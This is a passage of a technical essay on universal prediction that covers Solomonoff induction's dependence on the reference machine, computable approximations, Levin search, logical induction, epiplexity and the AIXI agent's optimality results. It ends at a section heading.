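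The 100 observations cannot distinguish the two rules, because both rules predicted them. Even informative observations may be too few to overcome a rule's initial disadvantage. If one rule predicts 100 bits with certainty and another treats them as fair coin flips, the data favour the first rule by 100 bits. If the first rule started 1,000 bits behind, it is still 900 bits behind.

If the next bit is a 0, it refutes the switching rule, and from then on M on V makes the same forecasts as M on U. By that point, M on V has lost about 1,020 bits and M on U about 20. The regret bound allows this 1,000-bit difference, but almost all of M on V's loss comes from one forecast. A similar machine could switch after a billion zeros instead of 100, with the same translation cost.

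Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general lemma behind such examples. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any hypothesis that a program can approximate from below, then

qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture, for any fractions q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 that sum to at most one. We can therefore choose a ρ that fits the data so far and continues however we like, and make q tiny. This brings the next forecast as close as we like to ρ's forecast, although every other continuation keeps some probability.

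A construction adapted from the same paper produces a universal learner that ignores its first 1,000 observations. The machine W reads 1,000 program bits and runs U on the rest of the program. If the nth of those 1,000 bits is a 1, W flips the nth bit of U's output. W is universal because 1,000 zeros leave U's output unchanged. When the program is chosen by coin flips, the first 1,000 output bits are random whatever U prints. M on W, after rescaling, therefore gives each of those bits a probability of one half, as does the uniform prior, which learns nothing. Its later forecasts do not depend on the first 1,000 bits either.

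### Which machines are reasonable?

V and W are obviously contrived. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* defends Kolmogorov complexity on the grounds that the program needed to translate between reasonable machines is reasonably short. It is hard to define "reasonable" without already favouring one language.

One proposal is to accept only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, which would prevent anyone from giving very short programs to rules that are complicated on the reference machine. But if U is the reference machine, V passes, because a short U-program can interpret V. V fails only if we also require a short interpreter for U on V. Someone who took V as the reference machine would then reject U under the same two-way test, because interpreting U on V takes 1,000 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects more generally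 that such a requirement "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine".

### Neth's dilemma

Another defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. For any two universal machines, each version of M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Neth explains that the two predictors therefore converge, by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. As both receive more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 under either predictor.

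The theorem does not fix a time by which the forecasts must converge, so it does not settle what to predict after 100 zeros. It also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. Neth accepts for the sake of argument that long-run convergence provides a worthwhile kind of objectivity, but argues that only predictors nobody can run achieve it.

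To see why, take any computable approximation A. The diagonal argument gives a computable sequence on which A never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half. Let B be a second approximation that gives half its weight to A and half to the rule that generates this sequence. B is also computable, and covers one more hypothesis than A. After twenty bits of the sequence, B always assigns the correct next bit a probability above 99.999%. The forecasts of A and B never converge on this sequence, because A gives the complete infinite sequence probability zero and B gives it at least one half.

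Defenders of Solomonoff induction therefore face a dilemma. They can appeal to convergence if they recommend the ideal predictor, but no person or machine can use it. People can use computable approximations, but different approximations may disagree forever, and the choice between them is again arbitrary.

Even if the approximations are only tools for estimating M's forecasts, and M itself converges, nobody can generally tell how close an estimate is to M's actual forecast. Two people could therefore have very different estimates without knowing whether more computing time would bring the estimates together.

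Computable learners can still agree despite the dilemma. If two computable mixtures both give positive weight to the source of the data, their forecasts both converge on the true probabilities. But this convergence is not guaranteed for every computable source.

### What reliability owes to simplicity

M gives more weight to shorter programs and learns every computable source. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that these results do not justify concluding that Occam's razor works because simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

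The proof of reliability uses only the fact that M dominates the other hypotheses, which follows from giving each of them positive weight. If we ordered the first million hypotheses from simplest to most complicated and reversed their weights, so that the most complicated of them got the largest, the mixture would still learn every computable source, because every weight would still be positive.

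The connection with program length also depends on how we describe M. If we fill the program tape by flipping a coin that lands on 0 nine times in ten, ten 0s have a probability of about 35% and ten 1s have a probability of one in ten billion. Two programs of the same length can therefore have very different weights. Yet Sterkenburg presents a representation theorem showing that biased and fair coins produce the same class of universal predictors, as long as the machines are suitable for the coin.

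A weak form of Occam's razor follows from arithmetic. The weights sum to at most one, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Any learner that covers infinitely many hypotheses must therefore give most of them very little weight. But this does not determine which hypotheses get the large weights, so we could give the largest to the grue rule.

The weights do affect how fast M learns. In Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the bound on total squared error is about fifty times as large for a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ as for one of weight 2⁻²⁰. A preference for short programs therefore helps if the sources we encounter tend to have short programs in our language, and whether they do is an empirical question. Sterkenburg concludes that the apparent preference for simplicity is actually an inductive assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that a computable process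 generates the data.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on language. They point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, by using a code that gives short names to whatever is likely under the prior. They propose measuring accessibility instead, which is the length of the shortest instruction an observer needs to obtain a piece of information.

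The full text of *Hamlet* takes more than a million bits to write out. But someone who has memorised the play, or knows where to find a copy, can specify it with just the words "Text of Hamlet". An AI program with a command line and an internet connection could download it with one short command. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything an observer can look up like this its information vantage point.

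More text does not always mean more accessible information. Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book. Next year's news is somewhere in the library, but directions to the right book would generally be as complex as its text.

The formal construction gives a universal machine a second input, a possibly infinite string q that it can read without adding to the program's length. The program's bits are still coin flips, but a program can now be short because it reads most of what it needs from q. The result is a version of M for an observer who has q.

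Let L(q) be this predictor's total log loss on the data x. Let L(q, p) be its loss if it can also consult p, the code of a rival predictor. The information that p contains about x, beyond what is already in q, is defined as

I(p : x | q) = L(q) − L(q, p)

If Lₚ is the rival's own loss, their main theorem states that

L(q) − Lₚ ≤ I(p : x | q) + c

where the constant c depends only on the reference machine. A rival can therefore beat the universal predictor by only as much as its code already tells us about the data, plus a constant.

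When p is available to consult, a short program can run it, so L(q, p) is at most Lₚ + c. Replacing L(q, p) with this upper bound in the definition of I gives the theorem.

The older regret bound depends on the length of the rival's code. The new bound can be much tighter, as three examples show:

- A language model takes ten billion bits to store, but anyone with q can download it with a 500-bit command. It can beat the universal predictor by at most about 500 bits.
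- A program includes a million random bits that have nothing to do with the data. These bits make the program longer, but do not help it beat the universal predictor.
- A program contains the results of the next 100 coin flips. It beats the universal predictor by about 100 bits, because it has 100 bits of information about the data.

A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain a program like the third. Suppose r bits of new code, with access to q and a supply of random bits, output a predictor. On average, the predictor's code contains at most r bits of information about the data beyond q, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most one in a million. The theorem also applies to human engineers if, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, they are physical processes that a computer could simulate.

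### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits total loss but does not determine individual forecasts. Suppose a variant of V can fetch an interpreter for U with a 30-bit command. Translation then adds 30 bits instead of 1,000, so if the first 101 bits are all 0, the learner's total loss is about 50 bits instead of 1,020. After 100 zeros, however, the learner still assigns a high probability to a 1. To change that forecast, we would have to change the reference machine or make the switching rule harder to access.

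Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that if q is finite, we could build it into the machine, which would make their method ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They keep q separate from the machine because people with different information can still agree on a minimal common machine. They suggest basing this common machine on physics and choosing it so that the constants are small. This convention is sensible, but it still involves choosing a reference machine.

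The learner's predictions also depend on whether past data are in q or in the sequence it predicts. As a learner predicts a longer run of zeros, the probability it gives to a 1 approaches zero. If we instead put the zeros in q and start a new learner, its probability for a 1 never falls below a fixed positive level, however many zeros q contains. This is because the new learner has to compete with rivals that we judge only on the new data, and one of them always predicts a 1 first.

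The theorem also applies only to log loss. If a predictor must predict each bit as 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes, a diagonal sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of the prediction, makes it wrong every time. Over a million rounds it makes a million mistakes, while the better of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most half a million. Both rules are too short to contain much information about the data, so a similar bound on the number of mistakes would be false.

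### A prior over machines

Another response is to spread the initial weight over many machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* defines a predictor that mixes the versions of M on all universal machines, with a "hyperprior" that gives each machine a starting weight. The method is meant for datasets of separate sequences, such as a collection of documents, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each sequence.

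In this way, the learner can find a suitable language from experience. Suppose V starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as U, but each new document takes 10 fewer bits to encode on U than on V. The two machines have equal weight after 100 documents, and U has 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as V after 110. More generally, if the documents come independently from a computable source, the learner's extra log loss over the whole dataset is at most log₂(1/h), where h is the weight the hyperprior gives to that source's machine. The average extra loss per document therefore approaches zero as the dataset grows.

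But the paper also proves that every such mixture equals M on some single universal machine, and that M on any universal machine equals some such mixture. A hyperprior could therefore reproduce the forecasts of M on V exactly. Learning a language from data still requires an initial preference among languages, and the paper acknowledges that its method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

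### An answer or a concession?

In the vantage-point approach, Ebtekar and colleagues concede the objection that no language is neutral. They drop the search for "some absolute notion of simplicity" and claim only that their predictor is nearly optimal for someone with a given body of information. Two observers with different information can have different priors, and the theorem does not establish whose forecasts will be more accurate.

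Ebtekar and colleagues can partly answer the objection that the prior is arbitrary. We do not simply choose what information we can look up, and an observer who uses all of it cannot do much worse in total log loss than any rival built from the same information. This bound is more informative than one based on program length because it explains why some very long programs cannot predict much better than the observer and why others can. But it does not explain why emeralds should stay green. Our libraries make "green" more accessible than "grue" because people have found it useful in the past, and relying on that past success raises Hume's problem again. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves say that we cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate.

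The size of the constant matters too. With 100 binary observations, a guarantee that allows 1,000 bits of extra loss is useless, because a forecaster that assigns 50% to each outcome loses only 100 bits. Over a trillion observations, 1,000 bits is a negligible share of the total, but the learner could still incur all 1,000 on one important forecast.

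## Universality under limits on computation

M needs unlimited computing time, whatever reference machine we choose. A usable learner has to stop, and by the diagonal argument, no computable learner can compete with every computable predictor. A more modest aim is to compete with every rival that runs within some time limit. Several methods come close to this, but most have an overhead that grows at least exponentially with the length of the rival's program.

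### Levin search

In 1973 Levin described a universal method for problems whose answers are quick to check. Factoring is an example, because finding the factors of a 600-digit number is hard but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program p of l(p) bits a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time. It checks each answer that a program produces and stops at the first correct one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the guarantee. For every program p that solves the problem,

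total time ≤ 2^(l(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

This holds because p gets one step in every 2^(l(p)), so it finishes by then unless another program finishes first.

The factor 2^(l(p)) does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor. For a 100-bit program, which is about twelve characters of ordinary code, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the program takes a microsecond to find and check the answer, the upper bound on Levin search's running time is about 40 quadrillion years. For a 30-bit program that also takes a microsecond, the bound is about 18 minutes.

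Hutter's own method replaces this factor with 5. It spends a tenth of its time searching for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest one. But it also needs a fixed number of extra steps, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if the relevant proof is 1,000 bits long. *The New AI* warns that either kind of constant can make universal search infeasible in practice.

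Neither method can make forecasts directly. Levin search would need to check today whether a forecast for tomorrow is right, and Hutter's method needs a formal specification of the problem. A learner must instead evaluate programs by how well they fit past data.

### Speed priors

A speed prior modifies M so that it penalises slow programs as well as long ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002. In one simple version, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print a string contributes 2^(−l)/t to the string's probability, where M would count 2^(−l). The predictor's log loss on the string is then at most

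l + log₂ t

bits. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, the predictor loses at most 1,040 bits on the first million.

Unlike M, this prior is computable. Programs that need more than t steps together contribute at most 1/t to a probability, so we can calculate it as accurately as we like by running every program for long enough.

Since the speed prior is computable, the diagonal argument gives a sequence on which it loses at least n/2 bits in the first n rounds, even if we can only approximate its forecasts. By the bound above, the program for that sequence must take at least 2^(n/2 − l) steps to print n bits. That program only has to run the speed prior once per bit, so the speed prior's forecasts must take exponential time to compute.

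### Prediction with expert advice

A cheaper approach is to compete only with a pool of predictors that we can actually run, known in this field as experts. The mixture bound already covers log loss. For counting mistakes, the standard method is exponential weights. The learner starts with equal weights on N experts, and in each round it copies one expert, chosen at random in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Over T rounds, a suitable η keeps the expected number of mistakes within

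√(T ln N / 2)

of the best expert's.

The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at 1. If the best expert makes B mistakes, the final total is at least that expert's own weight, e^(−ηB)/N. In each round, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηq + η²/8), where q is the probability that the learner errs in that round. Together, these bounds imply that the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most B + (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this bound.

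With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,860 extra mistakes. It holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary wrote after studying the learner's program. The diagonal sequence that makes a deterministic predictor wrong every time fails here because the adversary cannot foresee the learner's random choices.

Enlarging the pool of experts to every program of up to 100 bits would raise this bound only to about 5,900 mistakes in a million rounds, but the learner would have to run 2¹⁰¹ programs.

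### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used these results to answer Hume. He proposes meta-induction, which weights the available prediction methods by their past success. The regret bound is a theorem, so we can know, without assuming that nature is regular, that meta-induction does nearly as well in the long run as any available method. Ordinary induction has so far predicted better than guessing or fortune-telling, so meta-induction gives us a reason to use it. The argument avoids the circularity Hume identified because it justifies following past success by the theorem rather than by past success itself.

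*Implications of no-free-lunch theorems* (2023), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, reports two objections by Wolpert. One is that meta-induction is just another free lunch, which depends on correlations between the errors of different methods. The other is that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict a prior Schurz favours, which makes every frequency of 1s equally likely instead of every pattern. Suppose 100 gas molecules can each be in the left or right half of a box. A prior uniform over frequencies gives a chance of about 1% that all are on the left, while one uniform over patterns gives 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is much closer to how gases behave.

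Schurz can reply that the regret bound does not use a prior over sequences. It holds for each sequence separately and, like the bound for cross-validation, is compatible with Wolpert's tie. The objection about physics applies only to arguments that rely on the prior. A more serious weakness seems to be that the guarantee concerns total mistakes over a long run, so it can't be used to judge whether the next loaf of bread will be nourishing.

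### Logical induction

Limited computing time also creates uncertainty about mathematics. The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but most people do not know it. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, stated in terms of a market.

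Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The learner's probability for the sentence on day n is the share's price that day. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes more theorems as the days pass, and we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the theorems so far. A trader exploits the prices if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. The learner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

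For example, suppose a program outputs 0 on every input, but proving this for input n takes far longer than n days. If the price of "the output on input n is 0" stayed at 90 cents or less on infinitely many days n, a trader could buy on those days and make at least 10 cents a share. By never holding more than a dollar's worth of unsettled shares, it could limit its risk while its profits grew without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach $1, often well before the proofs are found. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" instead approaches 10 cents.

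Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Without that rule, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so it would trade at every price.

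In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs are logically consistent and dominate M, giving every string at least a fixed fraction of M's probability. But the logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day, because changing the prices on the first million days does not affect whether a market meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has "poor convergence bounds".

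### Short programs that efficient learners cannot predict

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. These generators exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers conjecture that they do, and modern encryption relies on this conjecture.

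Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator has 2,000 bits of code and expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An efficient predictor loses nearly a million bits on the output, but M loses at most about 2,300 because one of its programs contains the right seed.

Pseudorandom functions extend this to learning from labelled examples. A short key selects a function that is fast to compute, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell the function's values from random labels, even if it chooses the inputs. The random-number generator in JAX, a machine-learning library, works similarly. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

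A 256-bit key allows 2²⁵⁶ possible functions. If their values are yes-or-no labels, about 18,000 examples are enough to reduce the error to 1% with 95% confidence, by the PAC bound for finite classes. As in Valiant's argument about encryption, the obstacle is computing time, since a brute-force search could require trying 2²⁵⁶ keys. An efficient learner does little better than chance, while a competitor with the key in its code is fast and always right. Therefore, no efficient learner can have low regret against every efficient competitor.

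This limit is in one way stronger than the diagonal argument's, which relies on constructing a separate sequence for each learner. Here a single randomly chosen key will almost certainly defeat any given efficient learner. Unlike the diagonal argument, however, this result depends on a conjecture.

### Unpredictable inputs, learnable labels

An efficient learner cannot learn pseudorandom labels, but it can sometimes learn when only the inputs are pseudorandom. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees inputs one at a time and predicts their labels. The inputs can depend on each other in any way, as long as some program with a known time limit can generate them from random bits. The labels come from a fixed rule in a class of VC dimension d. One algorithm works for all such processes, without information about which one generated the inputs.

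The algorithm first generates artificial inputs by running random programs within the time limit. It lists every way in which rules in the class could label these inputs, trains a predictor on each labelling, and then uses exponential weights to choose among the predictors as real data arrive. If the shortest suitable program for the input process has K bits, its expected regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

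d log T + d · 2^(K + 2 log K)

The running time is polynomial in T for fixed d if the algorithm can call a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits given labels. But the second term is enormous for all but the shortest programs. With K = 100 and d = 1, it is about 2¹¹³, so the bound is useless for any realistic number of rounds. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that reduces this term to dK, which is 100 in this example, but its running time is exponential in T.

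The assumption about the labels is also essential. For the class of threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1, they prove that any learner that relies on finitely many such simulated runs can have regret proportional to T if the true rule can lie outside the class.

### Learners that run other learners

Levin's idea also works when nobody can verify an answer exactly, as long as its quality can be estimated on fresh data. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) uses this to build a learner that competes with all learning algorithms that run within a time limit. Given n examples, the learner takes the first log n Turing machines and runs each one as a learning algorithm on 99% of the examples. It then tests the resulting predictors on the other 1% and keeps the best.

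Suppose some algorithm within the time limit has expected error G(n) after n examples. For large enough n, the expected error of Nakkiran's learner is at most

G(0.99n) + 15√(log log n / n)

and its running time is only slightly longer than the limit. Like universal consistency, this is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the problem stays fixed while n grows.

The number of examples n that counts as "large enough" is impractical for all but very short programs. With a trillion examples, the learner tries about 40 machines, enough to cover programs of about five bits. A 100-bit program comes roughly 2¹⁰⁰th in the list, so the learner would not reach it until n exceeded 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Nakkiran calls the algorithm a theoretical curiosity.

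The learner tries so few machines because running more would exceed its time limit, not because it lacks data. A million held-back examples would be enough to estimate the error rates of all 2¹⁰⁰ predictors from 100-bit programs to within 0.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Neural networks can also run other learners. Abbe and Sandon prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that for any polynomial-time learning algorithm, there is a network of polynomial size that achieves almost the same accuracy when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each example. The theorem holds even with some noise in the adjustments.

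The network's connections and starting weights are specially built so that the training steps carry out the chosen algorithm, and an engineer would not normally use such a network. The result is a form of expressive universality over learning algorithms instead of functions. Like a universal Turing machine, gradient descent can run any efficient learner that someone builds into the network, but the theorem does not show what an ordinary network with random starting weights will learn. Because the emulated algorithm has to be efficient, gradient descent still cannot learn pseudorandom functions this way.

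### Information for a bounded observer

Kolmogorov complexity counts the output of a pseudorandom generator as simple, although no efficient learner can find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that take the learner's time limit into account. For random data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

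length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of pseudorandom strings for polynomial-time observers, even though a short seed determines the whole string. A deterministic program can therefore create information in this sense by turning a short seed into a long string that looks random to these observers.

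They illustrate the difference with cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, based on the values of neighbouring cells. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which means high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, a sign of substantial epiplexity. All three rules have equally short descriptions, and an observer with enough time could get the result by running any of them.

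The order of the data matters too. In another experiment, models learned from records of chess games that gave either the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder, because recovering the moves from the position is more difficult than working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the harder order gave higher entropy and epiplexity, meaning that the models predicted less well but extracted more structure. With little computing power, the order made no difference.

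These figures are estimates, because nobody can search all programs within a time limit. Finzi and colleagues use trained networks instead, and their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, far slower than the growth they observe in some natural data.

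## Universal agents

The learners described so far only predict. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what data it sees next. AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to this setting. Like M, it is an incomputable ideal. Changing the universal machine weakens M's guarantees by only a limited amount, but most of AIXI's guarantees no longer hold after such a change.

### The definition of AIXI

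At each step, an agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps each history to an action. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept after every history and action.

Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy in an environment is the expected value of

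(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of ½ has a value of ½. If γ is 0.99, the rewards after step 459 add less than 0.01 to the value in total.

The universal mixture has the same form as in Solomonoff induction, except that the probabilities of percepts depend on the actions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The sum covers every environment that a program can approximate from below, each with a positive weight w(ν). Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

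Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γV(h, a, e)]

This sum runs over the possible percepts e. The first factor is the probability of e, given everything the agent has seen and the action it is considering. In the brackets, (1 − γ)r is the immediate reward and γV(h, a, e) is the discounted value of the future. V is the highest Q available after the new history, so the formula applies again at every later step. The calculation therefore includes whatever the agent would learn from e and how it would use that knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as an implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring (trying actions to learn about them) and exploiting (using the best action known so far).

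### A score for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for a policy's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν, counted from the first step, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. An environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program. The score is an average over problems, like Wolpert's, but with much more weight on simple problems.

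The score also equals the value of π in the mixture that uses these weights. AIXI with the same weights is defined to maximize that value, so it has the highest possible score. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because one of the environments gives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors each day. The left door always gives a reward of ½. The agent can open the right door only once, and there are two hypotheses about what happens when it does. In the treasure world, the agent receives 1 that day and every day afterwards. In the fatal world, it receives 0 forever.

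If the treasure world has weight p, opening the right door at once has value p, and always opening the left door has value ½. With p = 0.4, a Bayesian agent such as AIXI opens the left door. It receives ½, as both hypotheses predicted, so their weights do not change. It therefore opens the left door again the next day. If the treasure world is real, the agent misses half the available reward forever, although it predicts every percept correctly.

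In sequence prediction, the next bit arrives whatever the forecast was, so it tests every hypothesis. An agent, however, may be able to test some hypotheses only by taking a particular action. According to Leike and Hutter, part of the prediction guarantee still holds for AIXI, in that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. Its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong.

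No other agent can avoid the problem. Suppose an agent first opens the right door on day t of T. In the treasure world, it loses ½ on each earlier day. In the fatal world, it loses ½ on day t and each later day. The two losses add up to T/2, so at least one is T/4 or more. The same holds on average for an agent that chooses at random. By contrast, a predictor that starts with equal weights on two hypotheses loses at most one bit more than the better one.

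The difficulty depends on the class of environments. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and its planning horizon grows without limit. But the class of all computable environments includes some in which a single action can do permanent harm.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter show how much a bad choice of universal machine can cost an agent. Take any computable policy π and any small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Then

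½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is also a universal mixture, by the same lemma that allows anyone to add weight to a favoured hypothesis in Solomonoff induction.

While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. If the agent deviates, only ξ can provide reward, and its share of the weight is ε/(1 + ε). Deviating is therefore worth less than ε, even if ξ would then give the maximum reward. AIXI with this mixture always follows π as long as the value of doing so under ξ stays above ε. Leike and Hutter call such a mixture a dogmatic prior.

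For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π and a small enough ε, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half.

With ε = 0.01, a predictor that used the dogmatic mixture would lose at most 7.6 bits more than one that used ξ. For an agent, the same change of prior can determine every action it takes, because the agent never collects the data that would correct the prior.

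Leike and Hutter's original version of the scrambling machine W applies random bits to an agent's first m actions instead of to the data. Every policy is then optimal for an agent whose objective depends only on those m steps.

Limiting AIXI's computing resources adds another weakness. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and uses one only if a short proof shows that it never overstates the value of its own policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a universal machine on which no program qualifies. While running a program, the machine also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and it would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine works normally. But by Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove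 their own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

Suppose that some policy σ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that produces the percepts in this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, or 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

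The proof constructs an environment in which one chosen policy succeeds and a rival fails, so it resembles the weaker reading of the no-free-lunch theorems. It also applies to much smaller classes of environments, because the one it constructs needs only finitely many states.

### Whose intelligence score?

The Legg–Hutter score ranks policies, but Leike and Hutter prove that the ranking depends on the universal machine. For example, AIXI defined with one machine has a particular first action, and an environment can give a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If a new universal mixture gives this environment 99% of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

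The dogmatic prior gives a similar result for any computable policy. For example, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score under some universal mixture.

Even on a fixed machine, an agent can score highly without learning. It could memorise AIXI's action for every possible history of up to 459 steps and then act arbitrarily. With γ = 0.99, its score would be within 0.01 of AIXI's. But even with only two possible percepts at each step, its table would need about 2⁴⁵⁹ rows.

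Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a universal machine. They acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural ones by weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the method gives no stable set of weights.

*From AGI to ASI* still uses the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence and identifies incomputability as the main obstacle. The score's dependence on the reference machine seems more serious, because even with exact scores, we could not say which of two agents is more intelligent without agreeing on a machine.

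### Optimal in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on the prior. It requires that

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0

in every environment in the class. Here hₜ is the agent's own history up to step t, V is the value of its policy from then on, and V* is the value of the best policy from the same point. The requirement is strong if the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1, and weak if only its average over time does. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

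Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. The conjecture fails because AIXI eventually stops exploring, and Orseau extended the result to any agent with a fixed prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the second action giving 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible values of i, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

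At the first step, the second action has a 25% chance of giving a reward of 1. Trying it once, and continuing if it gives 1, has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of "forever" becomes 102/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.456, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

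### Limits on deterministic policies

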